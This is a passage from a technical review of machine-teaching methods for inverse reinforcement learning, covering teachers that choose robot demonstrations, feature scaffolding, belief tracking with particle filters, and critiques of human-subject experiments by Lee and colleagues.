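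The experiments tested the omniscient and blackbox teachers in a simplified driving game with 40 short lanes of eight types, 800 cells in total. The reward had eight features, including stones, grass, other cars and pedestrians. The learner had some initial training on cars and stones and had to learn about the rest. Over ten runs, the omniscient teacher brought the weights to the target fastest, and the blackbox teacher was much faster than random demonstrations. On one type of lane, the blackbox teacher reduced regret faster than the omniscient one, because it selects demonstrations where the loss of reward is large, while the omniscient teacher uses only the distance between weights.

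A second version of the game exposed a weakness of adaptive teaching. The teacher's reward now included +1 for driving in the lane reserved for cars with several passengers, or −5 if police were present. A learner whose reward is a weighted sum of the eight features cannot represent this exception. Neither the blackbox teacher nor random demonstrations taught it the new type of lane. The blackbox teacher did worse overall than random demonstrations because it kept returning to the one lesson the learner could not learn and neglected the others. The problem disappeared when the learner's reward could include combinations of features.

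Kamalaruban and colleagues criticize SCOT for ignoring the learner's progress but do not run it. Yengera, Devidze and colleagues (2021), in *Curriculum Design for Teaching via Demonstrations*, do. Their own teacher chooses the demonstration with the highest ratio

probability under the teacher's policy / probability under the learner's current policy.

The teaching algorithm shows behavior that is likely under the teacher's policy and unlikely under the learner's. It needs to know the learner's current policy but not how the learner updates it. Yengera and colleagues prove a logarithmic bound, like the omniscient teacher's, for a learner with a linear reward in deterministic environments.

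In a similar driving game, again with 800 cells and ten runs, this teacher consistently outperformed both SCOT and random demonstrations, and it matched the blackbox teacher, which requires access to the true reward. SCOT computed its whole list of demonstrations before the lessons started, and when the list ran out, Yengera and colleagues continued with random ones.

This result is consistent with SCOT's guarantee, because the experiment violates the guarantee's assumptions. The learner took small steps instead of enforcing constraints. It also started with knowledge of some lanes, which SCOT didn't take into account. SCOT's derivation requires the reward to be a weighted sum of the listed features, but the police exception meant that it wasn't. The experiment doesn't separate these causes, and it includes no version of SCOT that repeats its list until the learner has absorbed it. For a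 learner of this kind, though, covering each constraint once is a poor plan, and repeating a lesson can be useful even when it adds no new constraint. Yengera and colleagues' teacher sometimes returned to a type of lane that the learner had mastered earlier, because the learner's performance there had got worse.

### Teaching across many environments

The SCOT grid experiments test the learner on the same map it learned from. Larian and colleagues test HSCOT, which chooses environments first and feedback second, on maps the teacher never used. They generated 50 environments in each of two domains, GridWorld and LavaMiniGrid, and held out ten. GridWorld has six-by-six maps. LavaMiniGrid has four features: distance to the goal, standing on lava, standing next to lava, and a small penalty per step, with weights of −1, −8, −2 and −0.05. The learner searched for the reward that made the preferred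 routes better by the widest margin. They ran the whole procedure ten times with different random seeds. The baseline, uniform teaching, drew the same amount of feedback at random across environments.

HSCOT's learner had zero regret on the held-out GridWorld maps with every kind of feedback, and close to zero regret in LavaMiniGrid. The learner taught by uniform teaching still had some regret in both domains. HSCOT also used fewer environments on average.

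| Feedback | GridWorld, HSCOT | GridWorld, uniform | LavaMiniGrid, HSCOT | LavaMiniGrid, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.3 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| Corrections | 6.9 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Comparisons | 6.3 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| Emergency stops | 5.8 | 6.9 | 12.0 | 15.0 |

(Larian and colleagues label these as counts out of 50 training environments, but with ten held out only 40 were available for training.)

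The differences in the table are small, and almost zero for corrections in LavaMiniGrid. Uniform teaching visited at least as many environments as HSCOT but still did worse, so HSCOT's advantage must have come from which environments and feedback it chose. Larian and colleagues credit the choice of environments, but their baseline picks environments and feedback at random, so the experiment doesn't show how much each choice contributed. Adding a teacher that picked environments at random and then chose feedback carefully within them would have separated the two effects.

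They also report that HSCOT covered 100% of the constraints on its list, while uniform teaching covered only a small fraction. HSCOT's loops end only when no constraint on the list is missing, so any run that finishes has full coverage, whatever the learner then does. The comparison is also unfair to uniform teaching, because a constraint almost as tight as one on the list does not count towards coverage. Held-out regret is better evidence, because nothing in the algorithm forces it to zero on maps the teacher has not seen.

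It is unclear how many constraints are on the list. Each comparison yields one constraint, so covering the list takes at least as many comparisons as it has entries. In GridWorld, uniform teaching with the same number of comparisons reached 7.2 environments on average. If it picked an environment at random for each comparison, it used about eight comparisons. But by definition the list includes every distinct constraint from the training environments, and 40 maps should produce far more than eight. The experiments may have removed redundant constraints first, as SCOT does, or the baseline may have drawn several comparisons from each environment.

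Full coverage doesn't guarantee low regret either. The appendix maps regret across one set of 50 LavaMiniGrid environments, including those used for teaching. Demonstrations, corrections and comparisons left no regret there. Emergency stops left an average regret of 0.188, with high regret even in some of the training environments, although the teaching had covered everything that emergency stops could show.

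Under uniform teaching, however, emergency stops did better than comparisons in LavaMiniGrid, although they had left the largest region of possible weights in the earlier experiment on a small grid. Larian and colleagues explain that the stops tended to come just before the robot entered lava, the feature with by far the largest weight. Two random routes rarely differ in how much lava they cross, so comparing them rarely constrains that weight. A few constraints on the most important weight can reduce regret more than ruling out a larger region of weights elsewhere.

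### What these learners start with

Every learner in these experiments receives the map and a list of features. The driving game suggests that when the list is inadequate, more demonstrations do not help, and a teacher that concentrates on the learner's mistakes can make learning worse. A person watching a delivery robot may not realize that the battery matters, or may suspect that the robot avoids a corridor for a reason that isn't in its reward.

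The learners also do a great deal of calculation. SCOT's 17 steps on a nine-by-nine grid imply about 51 comparisons between actions, each involving the long-run totals of eight features. The Bayesian learner tested 10,000 candidate weight vectors against these demonstrations. Its answer was approximate because it used sampling, but no person could do anything similar while watching a robot. Even so, the grids have at most 100 cells and the driving game has 800, so the results are weak evidence of how the methods would perform in a large building or on a real road.

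The Bayesian learners on the grids also started with a uniform prior over reward functions. People have expectations about a robot before it moves, so they may learn nothing new from a demonstration that rules out many weight vectors if they never considered those weights plausible.

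## Choosing demonstrations against what a person expects

A person learns most from watching the delivery robot when it does something they did not expect. They compare the route they see with the one they expected, which is called a counterfactual. The standard formula uses only one-action deviations from the robot's route as counterfactuals. In 2022, Lee and colleagues replaced these with routes that a person might expect, given what the robot has already shown them.

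### Why one-action deviations are a poor model of people

The delivery robot has six actions: four moves, a pickup and a drop. A six-step route therefore has 30 one-action deviations, five for each step. Lee and colleagues doubt that people work through such a list, citing evidence from research on explanation that people consider only a few causes and alternatives. Someone who compares the route with a single alternative obtains one inequality, so a teacher who counts all 30 may overestimate what that person has learned.

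Many of the 30 also make no sense as plans. In one, the robot pushes against a wall once and then carries on. If steps are penalized, the push is a waste, and if they are rewarded, the robot would keep pushing, so no objective makes a single push better than every other plan. The routes people expect usually follow from some objective, even if it is the wrong one. Someone who believes that the robot is penalized for crossing mud will expect it to avoid every patch, whereas a one-action deviation may avoid one patch and then cross the next. If the list leaves out the route the person had in mind, the teacher can underestimate how informative the demonstration is.

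Adding longer deviations to the list takes a lot of computation. *Counterfactual Examples for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022), a workshop version of the method, estimates the number of alternatives as the route's length times |A|ⁿ, where |A| is the number of actions and n the number of deviations. A six-step route with six actions and three deviations has 1,296 alternatives by this estimate.

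### Bounding the cost of mud from both sides

The robot's two-step detour around a patch of mud shows that crossing the mud is at least as bad for the robot as taking two extra steps. The detour sets no upper limit, so a viewer may reasonably conclude that the robot would go much farther to avoid mud. Lee and colleagues next show a map with two patches of mud, where avoiding both takes four extra steps. The viewer expects another detour, but the robot goes straight through the mud.

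For these numbers to work, the straight route must cross only one of the two patches. One crossing costs the robot as much as three steps, which is less than the four steps of the detour. Two crossings would cost as much as six steps, and the robot would go around. Going straight therefore shows that one patch costs at most four steps. (A figure caption in the 2024 paper by Lee and colleagues calls this a lower bound, but their text correctly calls it an upper bound.)

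The following map, constructed here as an illustration, has the same trade-off.

| Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|
| free | free | free |
| free | wall | free |
| free | mud | destination |
| robot, with package | mud | free |

The robot can go right, right and up, which takes three moves and crosses one patch of mud. The only route that avoids mud goes over the top and takes seven moves. Leaving out the final drop-off, the routes' feature counts for mud, recharges and actions are (1, 0, 3) and (0, 0, 7). Under the true weights (−3, 3.5, −1), the routes are worth −6 and −7, so the robot goes through the mud. The difference between the counts is (1, 0, −4), so this choice implies (1, 0, −4) · w ≥ 0, which limits the mud penalty to four times the action penalty.

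The one-action formula misses this limit. If the robot goes up first, its own policy then takes it through the upper patch, which gives the same feature counts as the demonstrated route and so no information. The other deviations add steps or crossings, and they show only that neither steps nor mud earns a reward. The formula does find the detour on some maps, so whether one-action deviations include the route a person has in mind depends on the layout. Suppose the destination is in the bottom right corner and the wall is gone. After one step up, the robot is five moves from the destination by the clean route. The route through the upper patch takes three moves but carries the same penalty as six clean ones, so the robot completes the detour.

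Together, the two demonstrations narrow the penalty for mud to between two and four steps, and the true value is three. The weights consistent with the first demonstration cover 7.4% of the surface of the sphere of possible weights, and the second demonstration reduces this to 3.5%. A single patch of mud cannot narrow the range further, because two routes between the same cells of a grid always differ by an even number of moves (unless the robot wastes a move against a wall). Several patches can narrow it further: if the robot would take eight extra steps to avoid three patches, but not ten, the penalty for each patch is between 2.67 and 3.33 steps.

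### The 2022 selection method

The method chooses such demonstrations automatically. It takes as input the robot's true weights, a list of possible demonstrations and a region B of weights the person might believe the robot has. At the start, B can be the whole sphere, or the half where actions lower the reward.

1. Sample m weight vectors from B. The workshop version spreads them evenly over the region.
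2. For each possible demonstration and each sampled vector, plan the route that would be best under that vector from the same start. This is what a person with that belief would expect. If several routes tie, the workshop version takes the one that is best under the robot's true weights.
3. Subtract the feature counts of the expected route from those of the robot's route. The difference gives a half-space, or nothing if the counts are equal.
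4. For each demonstration, combine the half-spaces from all m beliefs with B and measure the area that remains.
5. Show the demonstration with the largest ratio of the area before to the area after.
6. Replace B with the smaller region, sample again and repeat until no demonstration reduces the area.

In the mud example, once the person has seen the first detour, B contains only beliefs that the penalty for mud is at least two steps. In some samples the penalty will be five or ten steps, which implies a detour on the second map. The robot's straight route contradicts these samples and removes that part of B. Another map with a two-step detour would contradict none of the samples, so the method would not choose it.

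The workshop version maximized the difference between the two areas, not their ratio. Lee explains the change with the example of a long, narrow region. A demonstration that shortens it removes little area but teaches the person a lot about one weight. The change doesn't affect step 5, because the area before the demonstration is the same for every candidate, so the demonstration that leaves the least area has both the largest ratio and the largest difference. The change matters only when comparing gains across rounds or setting a threshold. The published pseudocode for the ratio mistakenly tests for a gain of 0, although the ratio is 1 when a demonstration adds nothing. Lee corrects one of the two tests but not the one that controls the loop.

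A larger problem is that step 4 credits one person with the inferences drawn from every sampled belief. Someone who already guesses that crossing mud is as bad as taking three steps expects the robot to go straight on the second map, and has no detour to compare it with. The method still records that this person now knows the upper limit of four. With enough samples, it even recovers the demonstration's exact BEC within B, because any belief under which another route would have been better produces an inequality that the belief itself violates, so the method removes it. The method improves on the one-action formula by comparing whole routes and tracking what earlier demonstrations have ruled out, but it does much less to represent a viewer who considers only one or two alternatives.

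### Introducing features gradually

A demonstration can give information about several weights at once, which may be too much for a beginner. Lee and colleagues borrow scaffolding from education research, where a teacher makes a task manageable by reducing the number of things that can vary. Their feature scaffolding starts the lesson with only two features and then adds the rest. It needs at least two because behavior reveals only the ratios between weights.

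To decide the order, the method lists all the inequalities that the possible demonstrations give and counts how often each feature has a nonzero entry. It hides the rarest features first. Almost every inequality involves actions, so they are a good reference for comparing the other features. In the delivery domain, the lesson starts with the trade-off between mud and actions, moves to the one between recharging and actions, and ends with trade-offs among all three. At each stage, the method discards every demonstration that gives information about a hidden feature and runs the selection steps on the rest until no more information can be gained.

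The next table shows a possible lesson in this order. The last column is the share of the sphere that remains, starting from the 50% on which actions lower the reward.

| Demonstration | What it shows | Area left |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step detour around one patch of mud | mud costs at least 2 steps | 7.4% |
| Straight through one patch, where avoiding mud takes four extra steps | mud costs at most 4 steps | 3.5% |
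| Two-step detour to a recharging station | a recharge is worth at least 2 steps | 0.76% |
| No detour to a station four extra steps away | a recharge is worth at most 4 steps | 0.42% |
| Through one patch to a station, where an equally long route has neither | a recharge is worth at least as much as avoiding mud | 0.21% |

Lee calls each such bound a knowledge component, a term from education research for a single thing to learn. The last component compares two features that the viewer has so far seen only separately.

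Feature scaffolding identifies hidden features with the one-action formula, which can overlook part of what a demonstration shows, so it may allow some demonstrations that give information about a hidden feature. It also becomes unwieldy with many features. Lee extends it to any number by going through all the combinations and notes that the work increases exponentially. With ten features, there are 1,013 groups of two or more.

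### Estimating how hard a test is

A teacher can check what someone has learned by asking them to predict the robot's route on a new map. The team's 2021 method rated a test as more difficult when its correct answer had a smaller BEC, so a beginner and someone who had seen ten demonstrations got the same rating. Lee and colleagues instead measure the overlap between the BEC of the correct answer and the region B of weights the person may believe. A small overlap means few of the person's possible beliefs lead to the right prediction. They compute the answer's BEC by combining the one-action inequalities with those from sampled beliefs, because either set alone may be incomplete.

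The mud example shows how much the person's beliefs matter. The table gives the share of B that leads to the correct answer on two tests, assuming the possible beliefs are spread evenly over the region.

| What the person knows | Test 1: the robot makes a two-step detour around mud | Test 2: the robot goes through mud, where avoiding it takes four steps |
|---|---|---|
| Only that mud and steps both cost something | 30% | 84% |
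| That mud costs at least two steps | 100% | 47% |
| That mud costs between two and four steps | 100% | 100% |

For the beginner in the first row, predicting the detour is harder than predicting the route through the mud, but after one demonstration it is easier. The detour is always harder under the 2021 measure, because the detour's BEC covers 7.4% of the sphere, compared with 21% for the route through the mud.

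The overlap is only as accurate as the estimate of B. When Lee and colleagues selected tests for their 2022 experiment, they assumed that every participant knew only the sign of each weight, even though participants would have watched the demonstrations by then. They describe this choice as conservative, and it also means that the ratings did not adapt to individuals.

### When an answer contradicts the model

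A teacher that models a person's beliefs with exact half-spaces assumes that the person draws every conclusion from a demonstration and never forgets. Suppose the robot has shown its two-step detour, and the teacher's model of the person has discarded every belief that the mud penalty is less than two steps. On a similar map, the person then predicts that the robot will go straight through the mud. That prediction fits only if the mud penalty is at most two steps. The two half-spaces share only their boundary, so the remaining area is zero. If the person had expected the robot to cross mud to save a single step, no belief would fit both the demonstration and the prediction. A teacher with an empty region cannot predict what the person expects next, so it cannot choose the next demonstration.

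In 2024 Lee and colleagues replaced the region with a particle filter, a standard method for tracking something uncertain with a set of sample points. Each particle is a weight vector the person might believe, with a share of the total probability. A demonstration or a wrong answer changes these shares but doesn't rule out any weight vector. After a wrong answer, the filter compares the person's route with the correct one and gives more probability to the weight vectors under which the person's route is at least as good.

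For a constraint d · w ≥ 0, with d and w both of length 1, the filter multiplies each particle's share by a factor proportional to

1 if d · w ≥ 0, and e^(κ d · w) if d · w < 0.

All particles on the consistent side thus receive the same factor. On the other side, the factor falls exponentially with distance from the boundary, at a rate set by the constant κ. Lee chose κ = 2 by trial, so even a particle directly opposite the constraint keeps a factor of e⁻², or about 0.14.

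The next table applies the formula to four beliefs about mud and sets the value of recharging to zero to keep the arithmetic short. The person sees the two-step detour and then wrongly predicts that the robot will take the straight path on a similar map.

| Belief about the cost of mud | Factor after the demonstration | Factor after the wrong answer | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.17 | 1 | 0.17 |
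| 1 step | 0.53 | 1 | 0.53 |
| 3 steps | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 10 steps | 1 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The filter can handle the contradiction, but it reaches an odd conclusion. If the four beliefs start with equal shares, it still favors a mud cost of three steps after the person answers as if mud cost no more than two. This happens because the filter uses the same curve for demonstrations and answers. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, which uses the same kind of filter, distinguishes between what a demonstration is expected to teach and what an answer shows the person has learned. That distinction would justify a steeper curve for answers.

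After many updates, a few particles may hold nearly all of the belief. The filter checks for this with the effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the particles' squared shares of the belief. A hundred particles with equal shares have an effective size of 100. If one of them holds 90% of the belief and the others split the rest equally, the effective size is about 1.2. When the effective size drops below a threshold, the filter draws new particles in proportion to the old shares and adds a little random noise so that the copies are not identical. It doesn't do this after every update, because frequent resampling can concentrate the particles so tightly that the filter can no longer adjust when the person changes their mind.

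When an answer contradicts nearly all of the current particles, the filter resets and adds new ones, most densely on the side that agrees with the answer. Lee took the idea from robot navigation, where a robot that someone has picked up and moved must work out its position again. An earlier teaching method by Huang and colleagues also assigned probabilities to candidate rewards, but it kept the same candidates throughout, so further evidence could not help if none of them was close to what a person believed.

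To choose the next demonstration, the teacher samples 25 beliefs from the particle filter and plans the route that each implies, as in the 2022 method. Nearby beliefs tend to imply the same route, so the teacher always picks the belief farthest from those it has already chosen. To make planning fast enough for a live lesson, Lee computed the best policies for 2,500 points on the sphere in advance and matched each sampled belief to the closest point.

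The filter does not have to track an individual learner. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* used it to generate one fixed series of demonstrations for all participants, aimed at misconceptions that learners were likely to share.

### When the assumed alternatives are wrong

All these calculations depend on knowing which routes the person thinks were possible. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied what happens when a robot that infers a person's reward from their choices is wrong about which options the person considered. In one example, a shopper buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed a cheaper pack with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packs concludes that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

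The robot in the study interprets a choice c much as a Bayesian IRL learner does, but it compares whole options instead of single actions:

P(c | w, C) = e^(β r(c)) / Σ e^(β r(c′)), summed over every option c′ in C,

where r is the reward under the weights w, β plays the role of α, and C is the set of options the robot believes the person had. The choice itself may be perfectly accurate evidence. If C is wrong, the sum in the denominator is wrong, and so is the inference.

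Freedman and colleagues simulated this on four grids of 20 by 20 cells with lava and a goal. For each kind of error, they drew 24 pairs of option sets, one that the simulated person had and one that the robot assumed. They measured regret against a robot that knew the real set. The median regret was zero for every kind of error, so assuming the wrong set often did no harm. The worst cases arose when each set contained options missing from the other and the person lacked the best option overall. Regret in these cases could be ten times the maximum for some of the other errors. In the extreme case, the person's choice is the worst option in the robot's assumed set under the true reward, and the robot learns the opposite of what the person wants.

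They also tested a mistake people might plausibly make. On a fifth grid, the simulated person took "goal" to mean the place where a route must end, and considered only routes that ended there. The best of these was long and crossed lava. The robot treated the goal as one feature among several and assumed the person had also considered a route that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. It inferred badly wrong weights and had a regret of 0.666.

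One of their theorems describes a case in which errors cancel out on average. It requires that the person would choose the same option from either set, and that each pair of sets is equally likely to occur with the real set and the assumed set swapped. Swapping them then turns a loss into an equal gain. The theorem offers little reassurance for teaching people about a robot if viewers mostly overlook routes and seldom imagine extra ones, because the errors are then not symmetrical.

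With exact half-spaces, the two errors affect the region of weights differently. In the example map with two patches of mud and a wall, the viewer already knows that mud is at least as bad as two steps. If the viewer doesn't notice the way over the top, the robot seems to have had no mud-free route, so its walk through the mud sets no upper limit on how bad mud is. The viewer's region is larger than the teacher thinks, but it still contains the true weights.

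Now suppose the viewer sees the way around but overlooks the wall. A clean route then seems to need only two extra steps, and the robot appears to have rejected it. The viewer concludes that mud is no worse than two steps. Combined with the earlier lesson, this implies a penalty of exactly two, which excludes the true value of three. Lee and colleagues rule out this kind of error by assuming that viewers know the map.

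A test may not expose the mistake. On a map with one patch and a two-step detour, this viewer considers both routes equally good and may pick the right one by luck. If the detour takes four steps, the viewer correctly expects the robot to go through the mud. With only mud and steps to compare, the smallest test certain to reveal the error has three patches and an eight-step detour. The robot goes around because it treats three crossings as equal to nine steps. The viewer thinks it treats them as equal to six, and so expects it to go through.

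## Experiments on people who only watch demonstrations

The methods for choosing demonstrations depend on guesses about what a viewer expects and how much they take in. Lee and colleagues tested these guesses in three online experiments, two for their 2021 paper and one in 2022. Participants watched a robot move around small grids, then entered the route they thought it would take on new maps. They were tested only after the lesson, so nobody corrected their misunderstandings during it.

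The three experiments had the same outline. Each participant worked through three domains, and each domain had a feature for actions and two features of its own. Geometric shapes and colors stood in for things like mud and batteries, so that participants could not rely on what they already knew about those things. The researchers told participants the features but not the weights. Each domain ended with two easy, two medium and two hard tests in random order. An answer counted as correct only if the route earned the highest possible reward.

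### Adding easier examples to SCOT

In the 2021 domains, SCOT needed only two or three demonstrations to show every binding constraint. The researchers doubted that people could absorb so much from so few examples, so their method in *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* puts easier demonstrations before SCOT's. It sorts all possible demonstrations by BEC area, groups those with similar areas, and picks one from every other group. The lesson runs from the largest area to the smallest because the researchers assumed that less informative demonstrations would be easier to follow.

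The method ranks suitable maps first by how similar they are to the previous map, then by how little clutter they contain. If two maps differ only by a single patch of mud and the robot changes its route, the viewer can see that the mud caused the change.

The first experiment, with 54 participants in three groups of 18, compared SCOT's demonstrations with the same number of less informative ones. Participants answered 61% of the tests correctly after seeing SCOT's demonstrations, 65% after medium-information ones and 67% after low-information ones. A learner that enforced every constraint would have done best with SCOT's. These differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.30, where p is the probability of differences at least this large if the type of demonstration had no effect), although Lee later wrote that the experiment confirmed that SCOT's demonstrations led to the poorest learning.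 The participants' ratings are slightly stronger evidence, since people tended to find a set of demonstrations less informative the more information it contained (p = 0.04).

The second experiment tested the effects of demonstration order and map appearance on another 108 people, who each saw five demonstrations per domain. One group saw the demonstrations from easy to difficult, another saw them in reverse order, and a third saw five highly informative ones. According to the paper, every lesson also ended with SCOT's demonstrations, but this can't be true of the reversed lessons. Overall, the three groups did almost equally well (p = 0.98).

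People who saw demonstrations ordered from easy to difficult and people who saw five highly informative demonstrations both averaged 64%, but the first group scored higher on easy and medium tests and the second on hard ones. The first group answered 89% of the easy tests, 69% of the medium ones and 34% of the hard ones correctly, compared with 85%, 62% and 46% for the second. Only the difference on hard tests was statistically significant, and only barely (p = 0.05). Reversing the easy-to-difficult order made no difference on easy or medium tests.

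The researchers offer several reasons why scaffolding did not help:

- BEC area ignores what the viewer already knows. Showing the same demonstration twice would count as equally informative both times.
- The area depends on one-action deviations, which may not be the alternatives that people have in mind.
- Many demonstrations gave information about several weights at once, so even the early lessons may have been hard to take in.

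The 2021 robot also had an "exit" action, which it used to abandon a task when the penalties for completing it would have outweighed the reward. An exit usually yields a single constraint, which leaves half the sphere, so the method ranks it among the easiest demonstrations. But people in pilot tests found exits hard to understand, which shows that BEC area can be a poor measure of difficulty. Lee suspects that they were looking for the best way to do the task and didn't ask whether the robot should do it at all. The team removed lessons with early exits by hand and dropped the action from later studies. Participants therefore saw a selection of the method's better lessons.

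The maps' appearance made more difference. On hard tests, people who saw simple, similar maps answered 45% correctly, against 31% for people who saw cluttered, dissimilar ones. The cluttered maps were deliberately bad, so the gap probably overstates the benefit over ordinary maps. The effect was not significant on easy or medium tests. People who saw the simple, similar maps also reported more effort and puzzlement. They could not rewatch earlier demonstrations, and some mistook two similar maps for the same one and wondered why the robot had changed its behavior.

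Some participants left comments on how they had worked out their answers. Two people independently labeled each comment as resembling IRL, resembling imitation or unclear. They agreed on 79% of the comments, and each put more than half under IRL. One participant described weighing things up to "see what is worth it or not in the game." Another described memorizing the patterns in each level and matching the robot's moves to them. Comments that resembled IRL made up 32% of the total in the first experiment and 68% in the second, where people saw more demonstrations. Comments were optional, so these shares may not represent all participants.

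### The 2022 experiment

The 2022 experiment compared the team's new counterfactual method with the scaffolding method from 2021. The team recruited 216 people through Prolific, a platform for online studies, and randomly assigned 54 to each of four conditions. Half the participants saw demonstrations chosen by the counterfactual method, and the rest saw ones chosen by the older method. Half of each group had lessons that also introduced the features gradually (feature scaffolding). All four conditions used simple, similar maps, and participants could now rewatch demonstrations before the tests.

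One domain was the delivery robot with its mud and recharging station. In the second, the robot received different penalties for crossing two kinds of tile. In the third, each action carried a smaller penalty if the robot had picked up a skateboard or was on a special path. Participants saw five demonstrations in each of the first two domains and seven in the skateboard domain. Without feature scaffolding, the counterfactual method would have needed fewer demonstrations than the others. In the delivery and skateboard domains, the team kept the numbers equal by having it select demonstrations with 70% of the largest possible gain, so this group did not see the highest-gain demonstrations.

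The new difficulty measure, based on a person's likely beliefs, predicted test difficulty well. Participants got 86% of the easy tests right, 71% of the medium ones and 40% of the hard ones, and they were less confident on harder tests. But the older measure, based only on BEC area, gave a similar pattern in 2021 (89%, 68% and 36%). The 2022 ratings were also based on the same assumed beliefs for everyone. The experiment therefore doesn't show that accounting for a person's beliefs improves the measure.

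Counterfactual selection had no significant effect on the overall score (p = 0.49). It did change which tests people got right. They answered 83% of the easy tests correctly, against 90% with the older method, and 44% of the hard tests, against 37%. They also rated the counterfactual lessons as more mentally demanding, and spent longer on each test. (The paper gives average times of 2.95 and 2.49 seconds, which seems too short for entering a route and rating one's confidence, so the unit may be wrong.)

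The table gives more detailed results for the four conditions. Its medium scores are approximate because they were calculated for this report from the other columns.

| Selection method | Feature scaffolding | Easy | Medium | Hard | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | yes | 91% | 68% | 45% | 68% |
| Counterfactual | no | 75% | 72% | 42% | 63% |
| Older method | yes | 88% | 75% | 35% | 66% |
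| Older method | no | 91% | 71% | 39% | 67% |

The low score on easy tests comes entirely from the group that saw counterfactual demonstrations without feature scaffolding. This group scored 75%, significantly lower than each of the other three. With feature scaffolding, counterfactual selection did as well as the older method on easy tests and had the highest score on hard ones.

Lee and colleagues report that feature scaffolding had no effect and suggest that three features may be too few for it to help. Its effect averaged over both selection methods was not significant (p = 0.18), but among people who saw counterfactual demonstrations, those who also had feature scaffolding scored significantly higher on easy tests, by 16 points. Feature scaffolding may therefore matter most when the demonstrations are surprising.

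The gain on hard tests is less certain than the loss on easy ones. Its p-value was 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and could have been affected by the team's decision to exclude four people whose test results were far below average. The group sizes in the paper (108 for the older method and 104 for the counterfactual one) imply that all four had seen counterfactual demonstrations. If they had failed every hard test, including them would lower the score from 44% to about 42%, and the difference might no longer be significant. Including them could only increase the loss on easy tests.

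Both changes also depend heavily on the skateboard domain, the only one where they were significant when Lee later analyzed the domains separately. In that domain, counterfactual selection raised the score on hard tests from 27% to 49% and lowered the score on easy tests from 77% to 59%. Since each domain counts for a third of the average, the skateboard domain accounts for about six of the seven points lost on easy tests and all of the gain on hard ones. The benefits found in 2021 for highly informative demonstrations and for good visuals were also significant only in that year's version of the skateboard domain.

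Lee thinks the skateboard domain is harder because it requires planning the whole route. A viewer has to add the distance to the skateboard and the distance from there to the goal before deciding whether the detour is worthwhile. With mud, a viewer can often consider one patch at a time. The choice of demonstrations plausibly matters more when the task is harder, but one domain is not enough to establish this.

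### The same final region, different answers

In each domain, all four lessons left the same BEC area. The older method ended with SCOT's demonstrations, which narrow the region to the policy's own BEC, so equal areas mean the regions were also the same. Apart from ties, a learner that enforced every constraint would have predicted every route correctly after any of the four lessons.

The participants got 60% of the hard tests wrong, and their scores on easy tests ranged from 75% to 91% depending on the lesson. The final region therefore doesn't determine what a person has learned, even when the map, the features and the number of demonstrations are the same. A teacher who stops once the region is small enough knows that the demonstrations contained the information, but not whether the person learned it.

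### Did the lessons move too fast?

Lee and colleagues suggest that the first few counterfactual demonstrations differed too much from what people expected and were hard to understand. Because the method favors surprising demonstrations from the start, a beginner might see a subtle trade-off before understanding the basic ones. The results on easy tests support this explanation because the loss disappeared when the lesson began with only two features. In 2024, Lee and colleagues added tests and feedback during the lesson to address this problem.

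The ratings of mental effort fit less well with the idea that people did badly on easy tests because the lessons overwhelmed them. If that were the reason, the group that scored 75% should have reported the most effort. Instead, the group with both counterfactual selection and feature scaffolding reported the most (a median of 3 out of 5, against 2 in every other group), and it scored 91% on easy tests. Effort and scores also didn't match across domains, since reported effort rose significantly only in the tiles domain and scores changed significantly only in the skateboard domain. People could also have rewatched a demonstration they had not understood, but they watched each counterfactual demonstration only 1.23 times on average, against 1.15 times with the older method.

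Lee also considers whether participants copied the demonstrations. The information needed for hard tests tended to come late in the lesson, so participants may have remembered the last demonstrations best and reproduced them. Copying would explain why someone might do better on hard tests without doing better on easy ones, even though easy tests should require a less exact idea of the weights. It also fits the 2021 results, in which five highly informative demonstrations helped only on hard tests and some participants said they had memorized patterns.

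Memory for the last demonstrations doesn't fully explain the 2022 results, though. The older method's lessons also ended with highly informative demonstrations, yet people taught with it did worse on the hard tests. Copying could still explain the difference if the last counterfactual demonstrations looked more like those tests. Neither paper reports how closely each test resembled the demonstrations. Comparing people's answers on equally hard tests that do and don't resemble the demonstrations would help separate copying from understanding the weights.

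Some of the mistakes may have come from planning. On the easy tests, a large share of possible beliefs about the weights would lead to the right answer, provided that the person knew which features were rewarded and which were penalized. Yet people in the skateboard domain got 41% of these tests wrong after counterfactual lessons. They may have mistaken a reward for a penalty, or understood the weights roughly but failed to find the best route. The tests were scored only as right or wrong, so a route one step too long counted the same as one that showed no understanding.

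### How far the results carry over

None of the experiments had a group that took the tests without seeing demonstrations, so the high scores on easy tests may partly reflect a sensible guess that the robot prefers short routes. The experiments also had no group that saw randomly chosen demonstrations. The results therefore compare the teaching methods with each other but not with ordinary observation.

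The participants were online volunteers with an average age in the twenties, and about two thirds were men. They took the tests right after each lesson, so the experiments didn't measure what they would remember a week later. An engineer who has to certify a delivery robot would have more time and a stronger reason to get it right. The engineer would also know what mud is, which the experiments deliberately hid, and this knowledge could help or mislead them.

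The tasks were also small, with grids of 10 to 25 squares and three features per reward. *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites research estimating that people can reason about around four variables at once. A robot whose reward has ten features would exceed that limit, and the experiments did not test whether feature scaffolding would be enough in that case.

Perhaps the most important simplification is that participants knew the features in advance, whereas someone watching a real robot may not know them. The 2021 tutorials also explained that a route's score depends on a weighted sum of the features. The researchers acknowledge that this may have encouraged people to look for weights when they would otherwise have copied the robot's moves.

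## Experiments that add tests, feedback or a statement of the weights

Tests and corrections during a lesson can catch a misunderstanding early. Lee and colleagues (2024) added both. Other experimenters asked people to fix a robot's wrong route, or told them the reward weights.

### The closed teaching loop

The teacher starts with the constraints that the 2022 method would teach and groups related ones into lessons. The two constraints in the lesson on mud are that a patch is at least as bad as two steps and at most as bad as four.

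1. The robot demonstrates the constraints, adding one new constraint per demonstration where possible.
2. The learner predicts the robot's route on new maps. These diagnostic tests look different from the demonstrations and contain distracting clutter, which makes copying harder.
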